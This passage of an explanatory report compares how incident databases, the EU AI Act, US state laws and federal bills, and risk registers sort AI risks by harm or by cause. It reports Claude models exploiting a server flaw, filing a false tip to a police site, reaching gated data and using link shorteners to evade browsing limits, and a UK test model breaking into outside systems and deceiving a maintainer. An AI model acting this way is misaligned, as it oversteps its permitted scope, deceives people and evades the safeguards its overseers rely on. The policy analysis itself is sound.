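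The outside systems affected, the credentials stolen and the records deleted were the same in September as in July, so a coder working only by harm could have left the entry alone, but the causal codes needed rewriting. The MIT team plans to reclassify the whole database with a better model, which will help with cases like this only if someone has added the later reports.

The assessment of the British test was more settled when published. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out on 23 October, nearly three months after the incident, alongside the institute's investigation. By then both organisations were examining what the incident showed about the model's alignment.

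### A false tip to the police

Smaller incidents can be just as hard to classify. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour on real websites, including some run by US federal, state and local agencies. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should have left alone, accessed data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its browsing tool. In most cases, it was working around a restriction instead of stopping.

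One of the forms was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. *Fortune* (2026) reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent the site a false tip in July. The site marked the tip as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Sorting by type puts these cases in different categories. The server could go under cyberattacks, the murder tip under false information, and the data behind a token under privacy and security. The link shorteners may not fit any category, because it is hard to say who was harmed. Most of the cases have a similar cause, though, in that an AI system was given a task and went about it in a way nobody had approved. Anthropic's main response, suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, also works on all of them at once. But the police need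 the type, because they have to know that an AI system can invent a murder tip, whichever company's system it is and whatever it was trying to do.

Here the cause was known before the harm, the reverse of the overdose case. Anthropic had records of what its model did, but it withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. A coder with only Anthropic's report would know a good deal about how a form came to be submitted, but could not tell whether it concerned a murder inquiry or a parking complaint.

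Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact and rates them as significantly less severe than the break-ins. That is fair, judging by the known damage. But the tip reached the police site, which marked it as spam. That safeguard belonged to an outsider, as did the maintainer's refusal in the British case.

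## What does the EU AI Act catch by type, and what by cause?

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. This is closer to sorting by type than by cause, since a use such as recruitment suggests which harms to expect. But many of the duties depend on causes, such as what the maker intended the system to do or how people could predictably misuse it. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules.

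Under the Act, a "provider" is a company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and a "deployer" is an organisation that uses the system in its work.

### Banned practices and listed uses

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine practices that Article 5 bans. They include scraping the internet for photographs to build facial recognition databases, and using AI to read people's emotions at work or school. Most of the bans describe a use and its setting. For example, an employer generally cannot use emotion recognition on staff, but a shop may use the same software on customers if it follows the rules for high-risk systems.

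Some bans also depend on a cause. The ban on manipulation covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Of the three overdoses in the first section, the one involving the fake clinic could fall under this ban. The one involving the model's error probably would not, because nobody used a deceptive technique.

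The ninth ban combines a type of harm with several causes. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a July 2026 amendment to the Act, added it to stop "nudification" apps. It covers child sexual abuse material and realistic intimate images of identifiable people who have not consented. A provider breaks the ban by selling a system whose purpose is to make such material, or one that lacks adequate safeguards when such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result. A deployer breaks it only by using a system to make such material, and the amendment's explanatory notes exclude accidental generation.

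Suppose an advertising firm gets round an image generator's good safeguards to make a nude picture of a real woman. The firm has broken the ban, but the generator's provider may not have, though it must respond to misuse that it learns about. If the safeguards were poor, both may be in breach. The picture, and the harm to the woman, could be identical. (A private person acting for purely personal reasons does not count as a deployer, so other laws have to deal with that case.)

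High-risk uses, the tier below the bans, are legal but carry duties on data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. The European Union's *Annex III* lists them under eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. To be high-risk under Annex III, a system must match a specific use listed in one of these areas, such as marking exams or examining asylum applications. AI in products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk.

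### Purpose, misuse and causal links

Whether a system matches a listed use depends on its "intended purpose", the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Intent in the MIT taxonomy instead refers to whether somebody expected the outcome. A provider may not have expected its recruitment software to disadvantage women, but the software is still high-risk because the provider meant it for recruitment.

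A change of purpose can also move the duties to somebody else. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a tool for choosing between job applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system and take on a provider's duties. Under the 2026 amendment, the chatbot's original provider must then supply information and technical help, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system.

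The provider of a high-risk system must also look for risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The phrase covers any use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour, whether careless or malicious. For example, the provider of a tool that suggests the order in which to read job applications has to plan for the fact that some busy managers will predictably read the top ten and reject everyone else.

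Causation comes in again when something goes wrong. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of several types of harm:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider of a high-risk system must report such an incident once it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally within 15 days of learning about the incident. The word "indirectly" matters because many systems only advise. If a manager rejects women on a tool's recommendation, the manager's decision does not break the causal link.

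The reporting duty still depends first on the list of uses. The patient in the chatbot case suffered serious harm to health, but no entry in Annex III covers general medical advice. Unless the chatbot counted as a medical device, the rules for high-risk systems would not require its provider to report the overdose.

### When the rules start

The Act also categorizes by timing. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or goes into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The European Union says the exemption is meant to support innovation and respect the freedom of science.

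The exemption delays the check on causes that arise during development. A developer can train a hiring tool on biased records without breaking the AI Act, although data protection law still applies. But the tool has to meet the Act's requirements when it goes on sale, so the developer must have found and dealt with the bias by then.

The Act may not cover harm that happens during development. If an unreleased system broke into somebody's server during a simulated exercise, the developer could argue that the exemption applied because the developer never meant to test the system in the real world.

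The rules themselves also start at different times. These are the main dates as they stand in December 2026:

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
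| 2 December 2027 | Rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III, originally due on 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, originally due on 2 August 2027 |

The amendment postponed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were late. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service briefing updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The bodies published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026.

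A high-risk system already on the market before the rules start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A company that sells a hiring tool to private firms in 2027 and doesn't change the design could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely.

### A hiring tool and a tenant screener

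Suppose a company sells a tool that scores job applicants and was trained on a firm's past hiring decisions. The firm mostly hired men, so the tool gives women lower scores. Annex III lists this use, since point 4(a) covers recruitment, including filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The tool would be covered even if it treated women fairly, because the entry describes a use and doesn't require proof of harm. From December 2027, the provider of a new tool like this must examine its data for bias and take steps to correct any they find.

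The provider would find it hard to get an exemption. The Act exempts some listed systems that perform only minor tasks, but never one that profiles people, and profiling includes automatically assessing their likely performance at work. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), adding a human reviewer does not help because the tool's purpose stays the same. The same draft exempts software that only translates applications for public benefits, so a tool that only translated CVs might also be exempt.

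Now suppose the company adapts its tool for landlords. Annex III never mentions tenant screening, so the answer depends on what the tool measures and who uses it:

| Tool | In Annex III? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores job applicants | Yes | Recruitment, point 4(a) |
| Checks job applicants' backgrounds | Yes | Also recruitment |
| Scores whether a tenant can and will pay the rent | Yes, under the draft guidelines | Creditworthiness, point 5(b) |
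| Ranks applicants for social housing on behalf of a council | Yes | Public benefits and services, point 5(a) |
| Predicts for a private landlord whether a tenant will be noisy or damage the flat | Apparently not | It assesses neither creditworthiness nor public benefits |
| Detects forged payslips | No | Point 5(b) has an exception for detecting financial fraud |

The second and fifth rows could describe almost the same software. The European Commission's examples of recruitment tools include one that combines work history, social media and financial data to label an applicant low, medium or high risk. A private landlord might buy a similar label for a tenant. If the financial data helps predict whether the tenant will pay, point 5(b) probably applies, but if the label concerns only noise and damage, the tool seems to fall outside the list.

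A woman whom such a tool wrongly rejects still has some protection, because EU equality law forbids sex discrimination in housing offered to the public. But she would first have to suspect that the software had disadvantaged her. The high-risk rules would have required the provider to look for the bias before selling the tool. Since the 2026 amendment, providers of unlisted systems may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct certain biases, but the amendment does not require them to do so.

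The list lets a company usually tell from its own sales brochure whether a recruitment product is high-risk, and the answer is the same in every EU country. A law covering "any AI system that may discriminate" would catch the landlord's tool, but companies would have to predict how each product would affect different groups, and the evidence might appear only after years of use. The Commission also argues that a short, exhaustive list spares most systems in the eight areas unnecessary burdens.

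When the law works from a list, small differences can decide whether a system counts as high-risk. Under the draft guidelines, a system that assesses a business owner for a personal loan is high-risk, but one that assesses the same owner for a loan to the owner's company is not, because the company is the main beneficiary. A provider may also be tempted to describe its product in a way that keeps it off the list. To prevent some of this, the draft treats several linked modules as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose.

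The Commission can add a use to Annex III through a delegated act, which is faster than passing a new law. The new use must belong to one of the eight areas and be at least as risky as the uses already there. Tenant screening could probably qualify, since the European Union's explanation of the credit-scoring entry lists housing as an essential service. AI companions do not obviously fit any of the eight areas, so regulating them as high-risk would probably require a new law.

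### Models without a single use

A list of uses works badly for a general-purpose model, because the same model may write both poems and malware. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on such models. The Parliament and the EU's member governments added one during the negotiations, and it is almost a separate law. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) built a machine-readable vocabulary for the Act's risks in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, but limited it to AI systems because the risk management process for general-purpose models was too different.

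The heaviest duties fall on models with "systemic risk". The Act's definition has three parts:

- The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
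- It must be able to spread at scale through the products and services that use the model.

The first part of the definition describes a source of risk and the second mostly lists types of harm, so the definition needs both kinds of category. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. That count measures neither a cause nor a harm, but a developer can calculate it before anybody agrees on what the model might do.

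"Systemic" has a broader meaning in the Act than in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which separates systemic risks from misuse. Under the Act, a terrorist's use of a model to build a biological weapon can be a systemic risk.

### The Code's four risks and three sources

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet their duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must show that it complies with those duties some other way. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. It lists the risks they must always assess and, separately, things that can give rise to a risk.

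The four "specified" risks are:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model makes attacks or accidents easier or more destructive.
- Loss of control. People can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence. The model helps with large or sophisticated attacks on computer systems.
- Harmful manipulation. The model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

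A developer cannot drop any of the four risks just because its model seems harmless. It must gather evidence, test the model, estimate each risk, and compare each estimate with limits it set in advance. If a risk is too high, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the model again until the risk is acceptable.

The developer must then search for other risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that developers compile a list of possible risks from the Code's broad types, which correspond to the harms in the Act's definition. Examples range from major accidents to damage to democratic processes. The developer decides which of these risks are systemic for its own model, and only those get the full assessment.

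The other list contains the sources of risk:

- Capabilities are what a model can do, such as find flaws in software or evade human oversight.
- Propensities are what it tends to do, such as deceive people, invent facts or discriminate.
- Affordances are what its circumstances allow, such as access to the internet, a large number of users or weak supervision.

Developers use the sources to work out how a risk could come about and what to test, but they don't have to accept or reject a source as they do a risk. For cyber offence by criminals, the important sources may be the model's hacking ability and how easily strangers can access it. The model's propensities matter less there, apart from its willingness to help, but they matter a great deal for loss of control. In Britain's July 2026 test, a capable model, a tendency to overstep the task and an open internet connection all contributed.

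This arrangement handles overlap better than a single list could. Loss of control is a cause, since a model that has escaped control could do almost any kind of damage, including a cyberattack. Under the Code, the developer has to assess both loss of control and cyber offence, and it can use the sources of risk to see where the same safeguard might work for both.

### Models that stay inside the company

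The Act only partly covers internal deployment. For AI systems, "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the EU, so an employer that builds a hiring tool has to comply even if it uses the tool only on its own applicants.

The position of general-purpose models is less clear, because the duties mainly concern models on the EU market. The European Union's *Article 3 Definitions* excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A recital (an explanatory note that creates no duties) suggests that purely internal use is exempt if it is not essential to a service for others and does not affect people's rights. But the same recital says the relevant obligations should always apply to models with systemic risk.

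Developers that sign the Code also commit to assessing systemic risk throughout a model's life. METR, a group specialising in AI evaluation, based its sample policy, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), mainly on the Code. The policy applies to models that a company develops, markets or uses. A laboratory that works with a new model internally for months before launch should therefore already be assessing it.

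The hardest case is a model that a company in California never releases and uses only for its own AI research. The model is neither on the EU market nor in service there, and the research exemption may also apply. If it escaped, it could still attack computers in Europe. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about incidents, including where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their security. Those requests do not settle whether the law applies to a model that stays inside the company.

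### Is the list of four too short?

In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had helped to negotiate the Act complained to the Commission that a draft of the Code made the assessment of many risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. The complaint had a basis in the law, since the Act's definition of systemic risk includes effects on fundamental rights and one of its recitals mentions harmful bias.

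The reply is that a systemic risk must, by definition, also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a small, old model can discriminate against women just as a new one can. Testing for bioweapons or loss of control requires access to the most capable models and a lot of expert time, which is a good reason to make those tests compulsory for the few companies that build such models. Annex III can deal with discrimination where it happens, in hiring or lending. The final Code also requires the wider search for risks, so discrimination and threats to democracy are not simply optional.

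This is a reasonable defence of giving the four risks priority, but it leaves much of the rest to the developer's judgement. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also describes, The Future Society and other organisations complain that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about such things as test results and how much computing power was used.

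The defence also assumes that Annex III will catch the ordinary harms, but the annex may miss those caused by the landlord's tool. If the tool runs on a large general-purpose model and predicts only noise and damage, it appears to be outside the high-risk list. The model's developer may also decide that biased tenant screening is not a systemic risk, because older software could do the same.

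## How do US laws and bills define the AI risks they cover?

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, so states have written the first ones. Laws in California and New York describe a kind of disaster and require developers of the largest models to prepare for it. Colorado's law covered discrimination by models of any size, but the legislature repealed it before it took effect.

### California's catastrophic risk

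California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). These companies must publish a framework explaining how they judge whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk".

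The definition of that term has four parts in the statute, which ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces:

- There is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to harm.
- The harm is large: it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes property losses above $1 billion.
- The harm arises from a single incident.
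- In that incident, the model does one of three things. It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Or, with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it evades the control of its developer or user.

Under the first part, it hardly matters when a risk arises. A model that never leaves the laboratory can pose a catastrophic risk under California law, while the EU's position on such models is unclear.

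The second part specifies both the size and the type of harm. A biased hiring system might cost women a great deal in wages over the years, but jobs they never got are not damaged or lost property in the ordinary sense.

The last part is a list of causes. Weapons help usually involves a human who means harm, while the other two routes put the AI system itself at the centre. This leaves an odd gap. Suppose a hacker directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network, and 60 patients die. The model did not help with a listed weapon or escape anybody's control, and a human supervised it throughout. On the plain wording, the risk of that attack is not a catastrophic risk. If the hacker had typed one instruction and gone to bed, it probably would be. (The EU's Code of Practice has no such gap, because its cyber offence risk includes models that help human attackers.)

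The comparison with human crimes also raises the problem of intent. A killing is murder only if the killer had a certain state of mind, so anyone who applies this clause to a model has to decide what would count as malice in software. This problem doesn't arise for cyberattacks because the clause lists them separately.

SB 53 has exceptions too. A developer can ignore the risk from information a model provides if the public can already get much the same information from a source other than an AI model. The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

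The definition also affects which AI rules California's cities can make. The state's *SB 53* overrides local rules adopted in 2025 or later that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. It would not override a city rule on biased hiring software, because it does not treat bias as a catastrophic risk.

### Sixty deaths or 5,000

The single-incident rule can exclude a much larger number of deaths than it includes. In each of these cases, a model attacks hospitals or medical devices with no human oversight, so the cause always qualifies:

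| What happens | Total deaths | Deaths in the worst incident | More than 50 in one incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attack on a hospital network | 60 | 60 | Yes |
| 5,000 separate attacks on insulin pumps over a year | 5,000 | 1 | No |
| 100 separate attacks on hospitals over a year | 5,000 | 50 | No |

The 5,000 deaths average about 14 a day and are 83 times the toll of the single attack. The third case falls just below the threshold because the law requires more than 50 victims. The same rule applies to money, so 20 thefts of $900 million each would cost $18 billion without reaching the threshold.

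Much depends on what counts as one incident, which the statute does not define. If one copy of a model attacked all 5,000 pumps as part of one plan, a court might reasonably treat the attacks as a single incident. That would be harder to argue if 5,000 customers had each started a copy for their own reasons.

Lawmakers could have defined catastrophic risk without requiring the harm to come from a single incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with the Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026 that omits this requirement. All three rows could count under the draft's definition.

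### Incidents that developers must report

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. There are four kinds:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and does harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

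The first and third kinds require only one injury, and the fourth requires none. Here, an incident's classification depends mostly on its cause. If the developer had lost control of the model that attacked insulin pumps, the developer would have to report even one death, although the single-incident rule might keep the same deaths out of its risk framework.

The list does not include wrong answers, so it does not cover the patient who was seriously harmed by overdosing on a chatbot's advice. It probably doesn't cover the British test of July 2026 either, because nobody was hurt and the model deceived an outside software maintainer rather than Anthropic.

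Developers have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not know the cause by then. Anthropic first attributed its 2026 break-ins mainly to a misunderstanding with a partner and only later to faults in its models. A developer that blames a badly configured server in the first week may not realise it has anything to report.

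According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the June federal draft's definition of a critical safety incident does not require actual harm, but it omits the clause on deception. The definition could therefore cover a near miss but might not cover a model caught deceiving its developer.

New York has largely adopted California's wording. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths, so it would not have covered an attack that killed 60 people. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* confirms that the amended law uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the requirement that the harm come from a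 single incident.

New York sets a shorter deadline, requiring developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened. Members of the public can also file reports. Each report must state why the incident qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that the act gives injured people no right to sue, so the families of the 60 patients would have to rely on other laws.

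(Illinois has enacted a frontier law too, with requirements for transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.)

### Colorado and discrimination

Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 dealt with one type of harm, "algorithmic discrimination". It covered AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people. According to Alston & Bird, the areas it covered included employment, education, financial services, healthcare, housing and insurance. It would probably have covered the landlord's tool that predicts noisy tenants, which the EU's list of high-risk uses appears to miss.

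The act defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from using an AI system and disfavours people on grounds such as age, race, sex or disability. Because the definition included impact, the discrimination did not have to be intentional. For example, a hiring tool that marks down gaps in employment might select 40 of every 100 men for interview but only 20 of every 100 women, even if it has no information about the applicants' sex. The developer and the employer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent such results where they were foreseeable. Because the definition covered only unlawful differences, an employer could still try to justify the difference under existing discrimination law.

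The act never took effect. It was due to start on 30 June 2026, but Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. Byte Back (2026) reports that critics had objected to the original's broad scope, its burden on businesses and uncertainty about how to comply. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 neither law is in force.

Colorado's new law covers automated tools used to make "consequential decisions" and drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* says employers and other users of AI will no longer need risk management programmes. Instead, people get notice and an explanation of decisions AI influenced. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) compares this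 with the rights Americans have had over their credit reports since 1970.

These new duties apply when a tool is used in a decision, whether or not discrimination occurs or is intended. If a rejected woman sues under ordinary discrimination law, intent may matter, since some claims require it. An explanation could help her decide whether she has a case. The new law also stops the tool's developer and the employer from shifting responsibility for discrimination claims by contract.

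Colorado's attorney general must issue detailed rules by 1 January. In mid-2026 LawFuel reported that enforcement depended on those rules and that a court had put the attorney general's action on hold.

### Three federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious federal proposals as of 4 December 2026. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

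Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on independent organisations to check the models.

The SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In this description, the Secretary's power to block a release depends on how dangerous the model is, and the danger does not have to come about in one of three ways.

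The bill would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow the Center to ban fully automated AI research. A limit on capability growth applies before anyone has worked out what harm a more capable model might do, or how.

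SAFE is a discussion draft by two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy. They published an outline on 19 November and were still asking for comments. The announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes emergency authority over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". That authority would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill passed, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027.

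### What "unintended" would do

The SAFE draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This is a causal trigger because liability depends on a lack of intent, which would normally help a defendant.

Hashim and colleagues give the liability rule one sentence, which does not explain whose intention counts. There are at least three possibilities:

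- **The developer's.** This is the broadest reading. Developers rarely want their models to hurt strangers, so they could be liable for a fraudster's scam as well as for a model that attacks somebody on its own.
- **The user's.** The scam would now fall outside the rule, because the fraudster wanted it. A model that broke into a stranger's server while doing an innocent job would still be covered.
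- **The model's.** This would exclude some of the worst cases, such as the British test attack, which was probably intentional under the MIT definition.

The last reading makes little sense for this bill, since Jacobs introduced the outline by complaining about models that break out of test environments and hack other companies. The user's intention seems the most natural test, because it separates a system that goes wrong from one that does what a criminal asks. But under that test, a developer could escape liability for a model that helped criminals far too readily.

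The phrase "third parties" also narrows the rule. The software maintainer in the British test would be a third party, but the patient who asked a chatbot about painkillers was its user. If the final text works that way, the patient would have no claim under it, however bad the advice was.

The account does not specify who must prove that an action was unintended. In an American civil case, the person suing normally has to show that each element of the claim is more likely true than not. If "unintended" is one of those elements, a small firm suing over a model's attack on its server would have to show that nobody told the model to do it. The developer and its customer would have the instructions and records that could settle this. The firm could ask a court to order their disclosure, but that takes money and time.

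Congress could reverse the burden of proof by making developers liable unless they prove that a user intended the attack. Developers would then have a good reason to keep proper records, but also to blame their customers, who might have given only a vague instruction.

A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risks, would let victims of a catastrophe recover damages "without proving negligence, defect, or absence of human control". This is strict liability, where a developer pays even if it was careful, and it would apply whether or not a person controlled the AI. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that such rules might not work and could restrict open-source AI. A developer that lets anyone download its model has little control over how people use it, so it would take on a risk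 it could hardly measure.

Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Trahan's separate CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. A bipartisan group of senators wants civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Law360 reports that the senators are targeting misuse, which a rule limited to unintended actions could miss.

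### The case for narrow triggers

With a short list of causes, a developer knows what to test and can measure before release whether a model helps with weapons, attacks computers without supervision or evades control. Colorado's 2024 act instead required companies to anticipate unlawful effects on many groups of people, in many kinds of decision, and one of the complaints against it was uncertainty about how to comply.

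Narrow triggers also focus attention on the worst cases. A court can order compensation for one wrongful death, but no company could fully compensate a country for a pandemic. There is a good case for special rules where ordinary lawsuits would come too late.

Risk definitions also limit government power, which is more controversial. In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had pitched to Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Anthropic called its proposals sensible. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's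 weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says the draft would arguably make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model.

Hashim's objection is strong, because a government that must prove size, cause and imminence may have to wait until it is too late. A fixed list can also go out of date. SB 53 requires an annual report recommending changes to its key definitions. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) questions whether a federal law could rely on the same method, since Congress passes far fewer bills than California's legislature.

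The main drawback of focusing on catastrophe is that it leaves out diffuse and discriminatory harms. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that SB 53 concentrates on catastrophe rather than bias, misinformation or privacy. That focus would be sensible if other laws reliably dealt with those harms. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, but Colorado has removed the duty that would have required companies to look for bias before anybody complained.

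Narrow triggers seem easier to justify for an order that stops a release than for a duty to report, because a mistaken order could cost a company billions. An unnecessary report takes someone a few hours and may contain the first evidence of a cause that nobody has listed.

### Five harms under the same laws

The table applies these laws to five harms. The Colorado column refers to the law that takes effect in January 2027, and the SAFE column refers to the draft's liability rule. "Unintended" in that rule is taken to mean that the user did not want the action.

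| Harm | Catastrophic risk in California and New York? | Colorado | SAFE draft | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model acting alone attacks a hospital network and 60 patients die | Yes | No | Probably | Cause and size in the state laws, cause in SAFE |
| A hacker directs the same attack step by step and 60 patients die | Apparently not | No | Probably not | Cause |
| A model acting alone attacks 5,000 insulin pumps over a year, killing one person each time | No, if each attack is a separate incident | No | Probably | Size in the state laws, cause in SAFE |
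| A hiring tool disadvantages women, though nobody intended it | No | Notice and explanation, but no duty to prevent it | Unclear, even if the tool runs on a frontier model | Type and cause in California and New York, use in Colorado |
| A chatbot gives its user a wrong dose and the user ends up in hospital | No | Probably not, since advice is not a decision about the user | Probably not | Cause and size in the state laws, the victim's role in SAFE |

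It is unclear whether SAFE covers the hiring tool, because a biased score might not count as an "action" against the applicant. The patient in the last row could still sue for negligence or over a defective product, and would then have to show what went wrong inside the chatbot or the company that made it.

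## How should a risk register be sorted?

A company can change the headings in its risk register in an afternoon, much more easily than a government can amend a law. The choice of headings still matters because organisations usually act only on risks above a certain size, and the size of each entry depends on how the list is divided.

### From a row to a budget

A register normally has one row for each risk. Under the UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), guidance for public bodies, a team records each risk with its score, its owner and what the owner will do about it. To get the score, the team rates likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two. It compares the result with the organisation's "risk appetite", the amount of risk that senior managers have agreed to accept. The team can accept a risk if its score is low enough. Otherwise, it can avoid the risk by dropping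 the project, limit it with controls, or transfer some of it to a third party.

Suppose a council's chatbot might give people wrong advice about housing benefit, and the team scores this risk 3 for likelihood and 3 for impact, which multiply to 9. If the council accepts nothing above 6, the row's owner, perhaps the head of the benefits service, has to propose a control. The owner might propose having a member of staff check a sample of answers every day, and ask for money for the salary. If the risk had scored 6, the council would have accepted it and nobody would have asked for money.

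Some of the toolkit's nine risk categories are harms, such as financial loss and danger to people or the environment. Others are closer to causes, such as poor governance or a system that works unreliably. An unreliable system could easily lose money and hurt somebody, so one fault may fit several categories. This overlap matters little while a team is using the categories to think of risks, which is their main purpose in the toolkit, but it matters more once the team has turned its answers into rows and started to score them.

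### A threshold that misses risks

Two examples with invented numbers show what can go wrong. A company runs a chatbot for its customers and has a rule to take no action on any row of its risk register with a chance below 6% a year.

In the first example, the company has a 10% chance each year of installing a faulty update to the chatbot's model. A faulty update does exactly one of three things. It sends customers wrong bills (with a 50% chance), locks them out of their accounts (30%) or insults them (20%).

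In the second example, customers' data may leak because of a stolen password, a software bug or a careless supplier. Each has a 4% chance of causing a leak in any year, and the three are independent. The chance that none of them happens is 0.96 × 0.96 × 0.96, or about 88.5%, which leaves an 11.5% chance of at least one leak. (Adding the three would give 12%, which is slightly too high because two could happen in the same year.)

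| Risk | Rows if the company sorts by harm | Rows if it sorts by cause |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty update | Wrong bills 5%, lockouts 3%, insults 2%: no action | Faulty update 10%: action |
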